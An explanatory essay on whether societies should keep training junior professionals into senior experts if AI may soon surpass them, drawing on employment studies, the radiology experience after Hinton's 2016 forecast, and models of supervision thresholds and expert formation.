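# Whether to keep training human experts if AI may soon surpass senior ones

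## How junior work produces senior experts, and what is in dispute

The expertise pipeline is the sequence of study, junior work and supervised practice by which a profession replaces its senior members. In medicine, law, engineering and science, it takes roughly a decade to turn a beginner into a senior expert, someone trusted to decide hard or unusual cases without supervision. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) has taken over a growing share of the drafting, searching and checking that beginners used to do. Employers have hired fewer young people in the occupations where AI can do most of the work, though economists disagree about how much of the decline AI caused. People also disagree about whether losing this junior work matters. Some expect AI to exceed senior judgment before today's beginners can acquire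 it, which would make their training a waste. Others hold that a society needs competent people however good the machines become.

### What a senior expert has learned

A lawyer two years out of law school and a partner with twenty years of practice know much the same law, but the partner is better at cases that fit no pattern. *Borrowed expertise*, a 2026 essay from the American research institute Brookings, describes a lawyer who spots the problem in a contract before reading it closely and a radiologist who feels that an image is wrong before finding the lesion. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which nobody can fully write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described it as knowing more than we can tell. Textbooks and written procedures contain codified knowledge, and a good student can have most of that on the first day of work. Juniors learn tacit knowledge by practicing alongside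 senior colleagues, which includes working through cases unaided, getting some of them wrong and having a colleague explain why.

AI can acquire some tacit knowledge. The Brookings essay cites a study of 5,000 customer service agents in which an AI assistant raised the output of novices by 34% and did very little for the most experienced. The software had learned at least part of a skill that the best agents had never written down, and passed it on to the novices. The essay classes this as information retrieval and keeps the word "expertise" for decisions under real uncertainty. In support, it cites an experiment in which management consultants did about 19 percentage points worse with AI than without it on a task that the AI could not solve, because they followed its confident wrong answers. That experiment dates from 2023, so the result on that task is weak evidence about what current systems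 can do. The more durable finding is that the consultants could not tell when the AI was no longer reliable.

### The bargain between juniors and employers

Employers usually trained beginners because they benefited from it. The beginner did routine work for modest pay, a senior corrected it, and after some years the employer had another senior. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) gives debugging code and reviewing legal documents as typical examples of this work, which is dull but mentally demanding and usually leads to harder problems.

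A model by Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, makes the employer's side of this exact. With the notation slightly simplified, the value to a firm of one more junior is

J = (c + pS) / (r + p + q)

Here c is what the junior contributes each year after subtracting wages and the senior time spent on supervision, p is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, S is a senior's value to the firm, r is the discount rate and q is the yearly rate at which juniors leave. In an invented example, a junior costs the firm a net $20,000 a year, a senior is worth $500,000, p and q are both 10% and r is 5%. J is then $120,000, so hiring makes sense even though the firm loses money on the junior every year. If AI takes over the routine work and the junior's net cost rises to $60,000, J falls to minus $40,000 and the firm stops hiring. It also stops hiring if the junior's cost stays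 at $20,000 but it comes to believe that a senior will be worth only $150,000, which makes J minus $20,000. Lambert and Schindler built the model to study remote work, but it shows that AI could stop firms from hiring juniors either by raising their net cost or merely by leading firms to expect that seniors will be worth less.

The bargain also has to hold for a long time. American doctors spend four years in medical school and then three years in residency for family medicine, or seven for neurosurgery. Their formation time (the years between entering a profession and being able to work as a senior expert) is therefore seven to eleven years. Most American states license a professional engineer after a four-year degree and about four years of experience. Lawyers get their licence soon after three years of law school, but large firms commonly wait another eight to ten years before making someone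 a partner. In the natural sciences a doctorate takes five or six years, and scientists usually spend a few more in temporary research posts before running a laboratory. Licensing times are minimums, because the law lets people practise alone well before colleagues start bringing them hard cases. The Brookings author estimates that an analyst needs ten years to learn to sense a flawed argument in a partner's draft, and that a firm that skips hiring juniors will be short of seniors after fifteen. These are one writer's estimates, though they are consistent with the training rules. Someone who starts in 2026 will reach senior work in about 2033 at the earliest, in family medicine, and between 2037 and 2039 as a partner in a large law firm. By the Brookings estimate, a firm that stops hiring juniors in 2026 will be short of seniors in about 2041.

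### Evidence that the bargain is weakening

The most closely watched evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, for a fixed set of firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million employees. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and tracks employment in each group by age. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose.

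People still often quote an earlier figure from the same study, a 16% relative decline. It uses data to September 2025 and a regression that removes shocks common to a whole firm. The first version, with data to July 2025, reported 13%. By the simpler measure the study now uses, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, so the gap has widened by less than the rise in the headline figures from 13% to 19% suggests. The gap had still not closed by July 2026. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reported that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower that month than a year before, the 34th consecutive month of decline.

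Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell because firms hired fewer of them. Those already in such jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. In occupations where people mostly work with AI, employment held steady or rose, especially for older workers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suspect that AI replaces codified knowledge and makes tacit knowledge more valuable. Their data only partly support this. Employment of experienced workers grew more in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, even after adjusting for education, but the link between codified knowledge and fewer young workers is no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment.

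Hosseini and Lichtinger studied the question at the level of the firm. They used résumés and job advertisements from 2015 to 2025, covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter once it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, under 4% of the firms but with about 16% of the jobs. Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. It then dropped at adopters, by about 9% relative to other firms after six quarters, while senior employment stayed on its earlier path. Here too, the drop came from slower hiring. In the latest version of the paper, from May 2026, Hosseini and Lichtinger also report that adopters removed tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for juniors but changed those for seniors little.

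A fall that starts within months of ChatGPT's release is suspiciously quick, since firms usually take years to reorganise around a new technology. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, though their data cannot test this explanation. They note that the fall could be temporary if those employers expected too much of AI. If they are right, some firms are already acting on a forecast about AI, as in the second version of the calculation above.

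Others read the quick start as a sign that AI was not the cause. In *Looking for the Ladder*, the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. They also explain how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter because no new 22-year-olds arrive. Each older group stays the same size because younger workers age into it as others age out.

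Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since tested the interest-rate explanation. Employment of young workers fell by about 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, and adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes that figure. The adjustment may be weak, because the sensitivity scores predate 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is perhaps stronger evidence against the explanation. But the Google economists seem to have been at least half right about timing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the payroll study's authors work, now says that with the fullest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier falls.

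Remote work is the rival explanation that is harder to dismiss. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most open to AI are largely those that people can do from home (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77). Either ranking, taken alone, predicts a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires going to juniors. When the analysis includes both, the effect of remote work remains and most of the effect of AI disappears. Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring, since juniors at home cost more to supervise and learn more slowly. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work in their payroll data, the 18-point fall shrank only to 15 points. The two teams use different records and define juniors differently, and nobody has yet fully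 explained why their results conflict.

Two weaknesses of the payroll study get too little attention. First, adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the 18-point fall to 9 points. Because AI is good at what colleges teach, it is hard to tell whether the adjustment removes a false signal or part of the true one. Second, the pattern is much fainter in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP sample but about 2 in the Census Bureau's large household survey, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. New York Fed economists, writing in Liberty Street Economics, also found little sign in job advertisements of a separate fall in demand due to AI.

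In some places the entry route has closed, whatever the cause. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) describes how leading South Korean technology companies stopped the open recruitment through which they had long hired yearly groups of new software engineers. Only 4.4% of the country's IT job advertisements were for entry-level positions. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that AI has reduced junior hiring in some fields since about 2024, but nobody can yet say with confidence by how much.

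In a newer experiment, Rost and Stephany (2026, *Will AI Replace Juniors?*) tested which junior work employers would give to AI. They surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026 and asked them to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Half, chosen at random, read that the work was standardised, such as data maintenance or simple research. The others read that it was still entry-level work but needed professional judgment and independent problem-solving. On a five-point scale of willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, managers averaged 3.2 for the standardised work and about half a point lower for the more complex work. Both groups thought human review of the AI's output was important, slightly more so for the complex work.

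These are stated intentions about a hypothetical case, and actual hiring may differ. But managers said they would keep beginners for work that takes judgment and give AI the standardised work through which beginners have usually acquired that judgment. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will then develop the experienced people they still want. Senior hiring may also fall. Over the next two years, 31% of managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners and 25% expected it to reduce their hiring of experienced staff, while 10% expected it to increase their hiring of experienced staff.

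### The missing generation and the two positions

*Borrowed expertise* predicts from these trends that future senior experts will lack the judgment of today's. The people who now get the most out of AI, it argues, learned their trade before AI existed, so they know what to ask and where a fluent answer is likely to be wrong. They will retire over the next twenty years, and their successors will have let AI do the work that builds judgment. No one will have noticed, because a junior's memo looks the same whether or not AI wrote most of it. A firm also can't protect itself by hiring seniors from its competitors if the competitors have stopped training them too.

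The essay's account of how expertise forms is persuasive, but its alarm assumes that AI in the 2040s will still need human experts to direct it and catch its errors. As support, the essay lists things AI does poorly in 2026, including handling unusual medical cases, working in programming languages too new to have much existing code, and noticing that a whole field is asking the wrong question. Present weaknesses cannot settle what AI will do badly in twenty years, and the two sides disagree about whether it will still need human experts then.

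Some people think the loss hardly matters because they expect AI to overtake senior experts soon. Their argument depends on the overtaking date, the date from which AI working alone does a field's senior work at least as well and as reliably as its senior experts. If that date comes before the mid-2030s, a student who enters medicine or law in 2026 will finish a decade of training worse at the job than a machine that costs far less. Several well-known figures in technology have already publicly called such training pointless. On this view, losing a generation of experts would matter no more than losing a generation of human computers, the clerks who did calculations by hand. The fall in junior hiring would then be an early and sensible adjustment, and the years and money spent on training would do more good elsewhere.

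Their opponents often doubt the date, but the more interesting ones say that even a correct date would not settle whether to keep training experts. They argue that a patient harmed by a bad decision is owed an explanation from somebody who understood it. Systems fail, sometimes many at once, and people who have never done the work cannot take it over at short notice. If humans are to oversee AI, some of them must be able to recognise when it is wrong. These opponents also argue for caution, because a profession that stops training in 2026 and finds in 2036 that it still needs seniors will wait until about 2046 for the first new ones. They have to show that people less capable than the AI could do these jobs, and how many such people a society would need.

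## The argument that training human experts will soon be pointless

People who call professional training a waste of time usually leave most of their reasoning unstated. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI working alone will match senior experts before today's juniors mature.
2. Institutions will let AI do the work soon afterwards.
3. A trained human will then add nothing to the result.
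4. Expertise is worth having only for its results.

Conclusion: training new human experts is pointless.

The argument works only if all four premises are true, so it is less secure than any one of them. If each premise is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

### What each premise has to mean

Premise 1 has to cover a senior's whole job, including the parts that are hard to test. If a machine reads ordinary scans better than any doctor but fails on rare ones, hospitals still need someone who can read the rare ones, and that person takes as long to train as before. If a student starts in 2026 and matures in 2036, but AI overtakes senior experts only in 2040, the training still yields four years of senior work, so it may not be worthwhile but it is not pointless. And if AI overtakes lawyers well before surgeons, the argument applies to law schools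 but not to surgical training.

In premise 2, "soon" has to mean within a few years. Courts, insurers, regulators and hospitals decide who may do expert work. If they take fifteen years to let AI do it alone, people who start training today will have careers in the meantime, and the argument supports only training fewer people or changing the rules faster. The law might also keep requiring a human signature after humans have stopped improving the decisions. Licence holders would then still earn a good living, even though their training no longer helped patients or clients.

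Premise 3 is stronger than the claim that AI will be better. A second opinion from a weaker doctor is still useful if that doctor makes different mistakes and somebody can tell who is right. So the premise holds only if humans can't usefully check the AI's work, don't handle any cases better, and never have to take over when it breaks down. Many doctors would reject it. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice the machine's errors. If that remains true after AI has overtaken senior experts, a profession will still need some human experts, though perhaps far fewer and with different training.

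Premise 4 is about value, and no evidence about AI can settle it. For the argument to work, the cures and judgments that experts produce must be the only reason to want people to understand medicine or law. Without this premise, the others support only the narrower conclusion that training people is no longer a sensible way to get expert work done.

### Who has argued this way

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, made the best-known recent version of this argument on the podcast *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* in January 2026. According to Fortune, he said that it takes "a super long time to learn to be a good doctor", that medical knowledge keeps changing and that doctors make mistakes. He predicted that by 2030 there would probably be more Optimus robots (Tesla's humanoid machines) working as great surgeons than there are human surgeons, and that everyone would then have better care than the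 American president has now. Moneywise reported that he also agreed people should avoid medical school and called it "pointless". Windows Central reported a milder version of the remark, that medical school will be pointless in three years.

In his reported remarks, Musk gave a date for premise 1 and assumed the other three. He did not explain why regulators and hospitals would hand surgery over to the robot within four years. He also sells the robot, and Tesla has missed ambitious production targets for it. Bill Gates says AI is moving faster than he expected, but he thinks nobody can know whether it will replace workers in one year or in ten.

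Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, had said something similar in August 2025. Fore (2026), in *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*, reports his view that "AI itself is going to be gone by the time you finish a PhD". He apparently meant that the field's main problems would be solved by then. He thought degrees in law and medicine take so long that students may be "throwing away" years of their lives, and suggested a niche such as AI for biology, or perhaps no degree at all. He also complained that medical schools teach outdated material and rely on memorisation, but that is a reason to improve the course whether or not AI advances further.

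Neither man explained how AI would acquire senior judgment in particular, but the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) propose a mechanism in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. When an expert corrects an AI's answer or settles an unusual case, the record becomes training data, and the next system can handle similar cases without help. Experts earn their high pay from cases that no system has seen before, and each one they resolve leaves fewer such cases. An expert gains little by refusing to share what they know, because a competitor with similar experience will sell it. The economists call this the codifier's curse. They also raise the possibility that much of human intuition is just the processing of data that nobody has yet learned to compress. If so, tacit knowledge protects senior experts only for a while.

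But they draw nearly the opposite conclusion from Musk's. In their model, AI gets better at doing work faster than people get better at checking it, so experienced checkers become the scarcest resource in the economy and society should invest more in producing them. This in effect denies premise 3, but mostly by assumption. Firms in the model can use AI to check AI, but with a large penalty on the grounds that the two will share blind spots. Someone who expects that penalty to be small could accept the rest of the model and still agree with Musk.

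### Advice to a student and advice to a profession

Musk and Tarifi were talking about what young people should do with their own lives, but the same forecast can justify one answer for a student and another for a state. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will take over a specialty by 2036. A cautious student might sensibly choose another career, and patients will not notice one fewer doctor. If a health ministry closes the training programmes for the same reason, there is an even chance that the country will still need these specialists in 2036 and have no new ones for years. The ministry can also hedge by training half as many people, an option a single student doesn't have.

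*The Grouser in the Radiology Reading Room* (Postal, 2026) retells a story from social media about a senior radiologist who opposed admitting new residents (doctors in specialist training). The radiologist said AI would outcompete them before they finished, so admitting them would be a disservice. Most of the colleagues who replied laughed at this. Postal answered that hospitals should keep such a gloomy teacher away from trainees, which may be good for morale but doesn't address the argument. A better answer is that residents are adults who can judge the risk to their own careers, and that a hospital also has to consider who will read its scans in 2032 if the forecast is wrong.

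### What happened in radiology

Radiology is the best available test of premise 2, because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, made the same forecast and gave the same advice about it in 2016. He told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists. He allowed that it might take ten, but added that "we've got plenty of radiologists already", according to the fuller quotation in The New Republic. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling. Gans now separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was an authority on whether AI could diagnose from images, but whether to stop training people also depended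 on hospitals, insurers and the rest of a radiologist's job, which were outside his field.

American hospitals did the opposite of what he advised. They offered about 1,300 training places in diagnostic and interventional radiology in 2022, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026). Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports a record 1,478 places in 2026, of which hospitals filled about 98%. The workforce has grown more slowly. According to a Yale study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, the United States had 38,306 practising radiologists in 2022. That was 12% more than in 2010, an increase only slightly faster than population growth. The American College of Radiology reports a 17% rise between 2014 and 2023. It also found that the share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5%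 in 2022.

Radiologists' average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and their caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs for radiologists, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

Britain has a worse shortage. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every department replied, estimates that the country has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs and will have 40% fewer by 2030. Over the past five years, the number of complex scans has grown by 5.9% a year, and the number of staff who interpret them by 3.9%. Three-quarters of departments now use AI. Of those that use it to help interpret images, nearly three-quarters say it has not affected their workload. The College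 represents radiologists and wants more training places, so its estimate of the shortage is not neutral, but the growth figures do not depend on it.

Students seem less confident than hospitals. The APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors, found that the number of applicants for diagnostic radiology fell 15.5% between 2023 and 2026. Applicants still far outnumber places, and nobody has shown that fear of AI caused the fall. But the physician who wrote the New Republic article knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. His advice turned out to be poor even for them, since a student who ignored it would now be entering one of the best-paid specialties in medicine.

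It would have been much worse for the profession. Suppose American hospitals had admitted no new radiology residents from 2017 on. Those admitted in 2017 would normally have finished in 2022, so five years of graduates would now be missing. At more than 1,000 a year, that is over 5,000 people, or roughly one radiologist in seven. If hospitals started admitting residents again in 2027, the first would finish in about 2032. The Decoder, a news site on AI, was right to say that the harm to patients could have been severe.

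Hinton conceded part of this in May 2025. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told the *New York Times* he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and a radiologist together to interpret most medical images. That concedes much more than the timing, because hospitals would still need to have radiologists trained.

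Patrick O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, suggest that AI may preserve an occupation while removing the way into it. Junior hiring has fallen in some occupations, but the way into radiology has widened. This may be because residents enter through formal training posts, whereas a law firm or software company can stop hiring beginners.

### Why capability did not lead to replacement

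Part of the reason is that AI was less capable than it looked. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published in Works in Progress, the researcher Deena Mousa describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since cleared more than 700 radiology models, but most detect a single finding in one type of image. Their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital where they were not tested. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. No hospital could have replaced its radiologists with such tools even if the law had allowed it, so this evidence counts against premise 1 but does not test premise 2.

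Institutions caused some of the delay too. The FDA has much stricter requirements for software that works without a doctor. For example, the software must reject any scan it isn't designed to read. A developer that retrains an approved model has to apply again. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A few systems have overcome these barriers, including IDx-DR, which screens for eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor reading the image. Its maker compensates clinics for harm caused by its errors if they have followed the label.

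Radiologists also do more than read scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader of the essay fairly objected that the other 64% includes meals, teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists do not do. For a radiologist who mostly reads scans, the share of the job that AI could take over is surely higher.

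Finally, faster reading led doctors to order more scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one in Vancouver found that its radiologists became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT. No radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American rose by 60%. But extra demand protects radiologists only as long as the extra scans need a human reader.

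### Why the delay may not last

Nine years after CheXNet, American hospitals still pay radiologists to read chest X-rays. If institutions took that long to act after AI had matched senior experts at the whole job, premise 2 would be false for many of today's students. Gans finds the record reassuring more generally, because people had seen radiologists as an early warning for other jobs at risk from AI, and radiologists still have work.

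Radiologists have kept their jobs through a decade of AI tools, but most of those tools were narrow, so this is little evidence of how hospitals would treat a system that could do the whole job. Mousa accepts that sharp increases in capability could change the outlook. Christoph Herpfer, an economist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs should be reasonably safe in the medium run, but he made an exception for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Premise 1 assumes something close to that, at least within each profession, so someone who accepts it can agree with everything Herpfer says about radiology and still expect the next decade to differ from the last.

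The shortage itself gives hospitals a reason to push for replacing radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, the largest such system in the country, said in March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulators allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. Katz wants AI to read mammograms first and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones, and two other hospital chiefs on the same panel were enthusiastic. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that reading by AI alone would immediately injure and kill patients. Neither is neutral, since Katz would save money and Suhail's profession would lose work. But in 2016 the debate did not include an institution that wanted to replace experts and named the rule stopping it.

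Rules can also change quickly, sometimes before the evidence is available. The FDA approved early computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998, and from 2001 the US government paid radiologists $7 more for each screening mammogram on which they used it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms had found that clinics with the software performed 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. The comparison is imperfect because that software assisted doctors and did not replace them. Still, it suggests that how fast a tool is adopted depends heavily on what insurers will pay for, which a government can change with a single decision.

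The growth in training places also does not show that the new radiologists will be needed. Hospitals that added places in 2026 were making a forecast, as Hinton was. The Royal College estimates that 10% more places would save Britain £100 million after ten years and close half the shortfall, but it assumes that productivity will rise by only 1.9% a year. If AI overtakes radiologists in that time, productivity will rise much faster and both figures will change. The estimate is a sound answer to the present shortage, but it depends on premise 1 being false.

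### Whether expertise matters only for its results

Now suppose that AI does match senior experts, that institutions let it work alone and that a trained human adds nothing. Should anyone still train? Catalini and colleagues set out two opposed positions on human and AI welfare, using one formula for total welfare over time:

W = ∫ e^(−rt) [U(C) + λV(X)] dt

Here C is what humans consume and U is the welfare they get from it. X is unchecked AI activity that departs from what people wanted, V is whatever value X has for the AI systems themselves, and r is the discount rate applied to the future. If AI does 1,000 units of work, people leave 40% of it unchecked, and a tenth of the unchecked work departs from what they wanted, then X is 40. The crucial term, λ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far society regards AI as its rightful heir.

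With λ at 0, AI is only a tool and the 40 units are a loss. Catalini and colleagues call this the parasite view. With λ at 1, AI systems are humanity's descendants and the 40 units are their proper share. On this "successor view", the disappearance of the junior work that trained human experts is "not a crisis, but a retirement". It would be acceptable even if human consumption fell to zero, provided the AI civilisation gained enough to compensate. The three economists describe this view without adopting it, and they recommend keeping humans capable of directing AI.

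The successor view leads to Musk's conclusion from different premises. Musk promises better care for human patients, which counts in full even if λ is 0. The successor view also requires believing that AI systems have a welfare of their own and that it could outweigh what humans lose. The formula allows for both claims but supports neither. X is also a strange inheritance, since it consists by definition of activity that goes against human intentions. That objection is not decisive, because parents often accept that their children want different things, but most would want to know their heirs fairly well before handing over their property. Catalini and colleagues say that the outcome of such a succession depends entirely on alignment, which here means whether the successors keep human values. Somebody competent has to judge that before the handover. So the successor view could at most justify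 ending human apprenticeship once a handover had gone well, and it gives no reason to stop training people in 2026.

The opposite view is that human understanding is valuable in itself, which would make premise 4 false. On this view, a world in which some people understand why a treatment works is better than one in which patients recover just as well and nobody understands why. Anyone who has worked through a proof they could have looked up, or learned to play a piece they could have streamed, probably has some sympathy with this. Catalini and colleagues come close to this view when they write that human survival will depend on the capacity to "steer, understand, and stand behind the meaning of what is created", but their reasons are mainly practical. They doubt that a less capable species can count on a far more capable one to share its goals.

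The value of understanding is a good reason to let people study medicine, and perhaps to pay some of them to do it. But it does not determine how many people to train, and it hardly justifies making them spend years on night shifts. A country with 38,000 radiologists might preserve that understanding with a few hundred.

Those few hundred would need more than books, at least if understanding includes tacit knowledge. In the same model, with the notation slightly changed, the stock of human experience S changes each year by

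δE^γ (M + σQ)^(1−γ) − kS

E is time spent in formal education, M is time spent doing real work and Q is time spent practising in simulations, which is weighted by how realistic they are (σ, from 0 to 1). γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much theory matters relative to practice, δ is the speed of learning and k is the rate at which experience fades. Education multiplies practice, so if AI does all the real work and nobody practises in simulations, the first term is zero however long people study. If k were 5% a year, an invented figure, half the experience would then be gone in about fourteen years. Catalini and colleagues think AI can supply simulations that teach more efficiently than today's training on the job. If they are right, people could preserve expert understanding for its own sake without the junior jobs that AI is taking over.

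## What it means for AI to surpass a senior expert

The argument against training rests on a forecast that AI will match senior experts before today's juniors become senior. A senior expert has to be good at several different things, and AI can be far ahead at one of them while nobody knows how well it does another. Headlines about AI beating doctors at diagnosis, or solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, therefore don't establish that it has already matched senior experts.

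### From exam questions to rare emergencies

AI can beat an expert most easily on a test. A question on a cardiology exam gives every relevant fact in a short description, and somebody has already settled the right answer. Managing a whole case is harder because the patient may forget to mention a drug, the referral letter may give the wrong dose, and the doctor has to decide what to find out before deciding what to do.

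A year of work in one post is harder still. A cardiologist has to notice in June that a treatment begun in March isn't working, choose which of forty patients can wait, and learn whose reports to distrust. Rare cases where errors do serious harm are the hardest. For example, a tear in the aorta can kill if missed, but it can feel like indigestion to the patient, and a doctor may see very few in a career.

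AI reaches the overtaking date only when it can do all of this as reliably as senior experts. Reliability matters because a good average can hide terrible mistakes. Suppose an expert gets 50 cases in 1,000 wrong and each error costs $1,000 to put right. An AI gets only 10 wrong. Nine of those errors also cost $1,000 each, but the tenth costs $100,000. The AI makes a fifth as many errors, yet its errors cost $109,000 in total and the expert's cost $50,000. A test of 200 cases would probably not reveal this, because an error that happens once in 1,000 cases would be absent from it about 82% of the time.

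### The supervision threshold

An AI that is more accurate than the average expert may still need an expert to review its work. The economist Luis Garicano has drawn attention to the supervision threshold, the level of AI quality beyond which human review no longer improves the result. In an invented example, an expert working alone gets 50 cases in 1,000 wrong. When she reviews an AI's answers, she catches 60% of its errors but overrules 1% of its correct answers.

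| AI's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she catches | Errors she adds | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 9 | 49 |
| 40 | 24 | 10 | 26 |
| 16 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 12 |

An AI that makes 40 errors is already better than the expert, but a hospital that dismissed her would go from 26 errors to 40. At 16 errors her review makes no difference, and at 5 it more than doubles them. In general, review helps as long as the AI's error rate is above

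f / (c + f)

where c is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches and f is the share of its correct answers that she spoils. Here that is 0.01 / 0.61, or about 1.6%. The AI overtakes the expert when its error rate falls below 5%, but it crosses the supervision threshold only at 1.6%. Between the two, patients are better off if the hospital keeps an expert who is worse than the machine.

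The threshold depends heavily on the reviewer. If she spoils only one correct answer in 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.17%, and she stays useful for much longer. If she catches only 10% of errors and still spoils 1% of correct answers, it rises to about 9%, so her review does harm even before the AI has caught up with her. A profession could therefore cross the threshold early because its members had become poor at checking. Premise 3 of the argument against training, that a trained human will add nothing, assumes that AI has crossed the threshold in both ordinary and rare cases.

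*AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025), a talk at the University of Hong Kong, uses a related measure, R, which is the value of an expert working with AI divided by the value of AI alone. At the supervision threshold, R has fallen to 1. A theory of apprenticeship by Garicano and Luis Rayo implies that training is safe only while R is above e, about 2.7. Employers could therefore lose their reason to train juniors long before AI can do without experts. For example, an expert who doubles the value of what AI produces has an R of 2, so her review is still well worth having, but by this rule employers will already be cutting back on training.

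Garicano also sorted AI systems by whether they can work alone and whether they have basic or expert knowledge. Only an autonomous system with expert knowledge would replace senior people in large numbers, and even then he thought firms might keep a few "super-experts" for problems it couldn't solve. His September 2025 judgment that generative AI mostly had basic knowledge was fair at the time but is now out of date.

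### Diagnoses, documents and other single pieces of work

The best-known recent result in medicine concerns o1-preview, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. Tanner (2026) reports in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* that in a Harvard-led study, the model matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency triage, recommending tests and managing cases. The study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, by Brodeur and colleagues, describes five experiments with written cases and one with real patients. In the experiment with real patients, the researchers randomly selected emergency patients from a Boston hospital and compared the model's second opinions with those of two senior physicians at three points between arrival and admission. At the first point, triage, the model gave the right diagnosis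 or one very close to it in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about half for the physicians.

The results from real patients are the stronger evidence, because nobody had tidied up their records for use as a test case. But the physicians worked from the same text as the model and could not examine or question anyone, which is much of what they are good at. The study therefore shows that AI can beat senior doctors at diagnosing from notes, but not that it could have gathered the information in them. On the other hand, o1-preview is more than two years old, and current models are much stronger.

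OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of professions. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experienced people in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers, to turn real pieces of their work into tasks. Others in the same occupation then compared an AI's version with a human's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, from September 2025, they judged the best model's work as good as the human's or better in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

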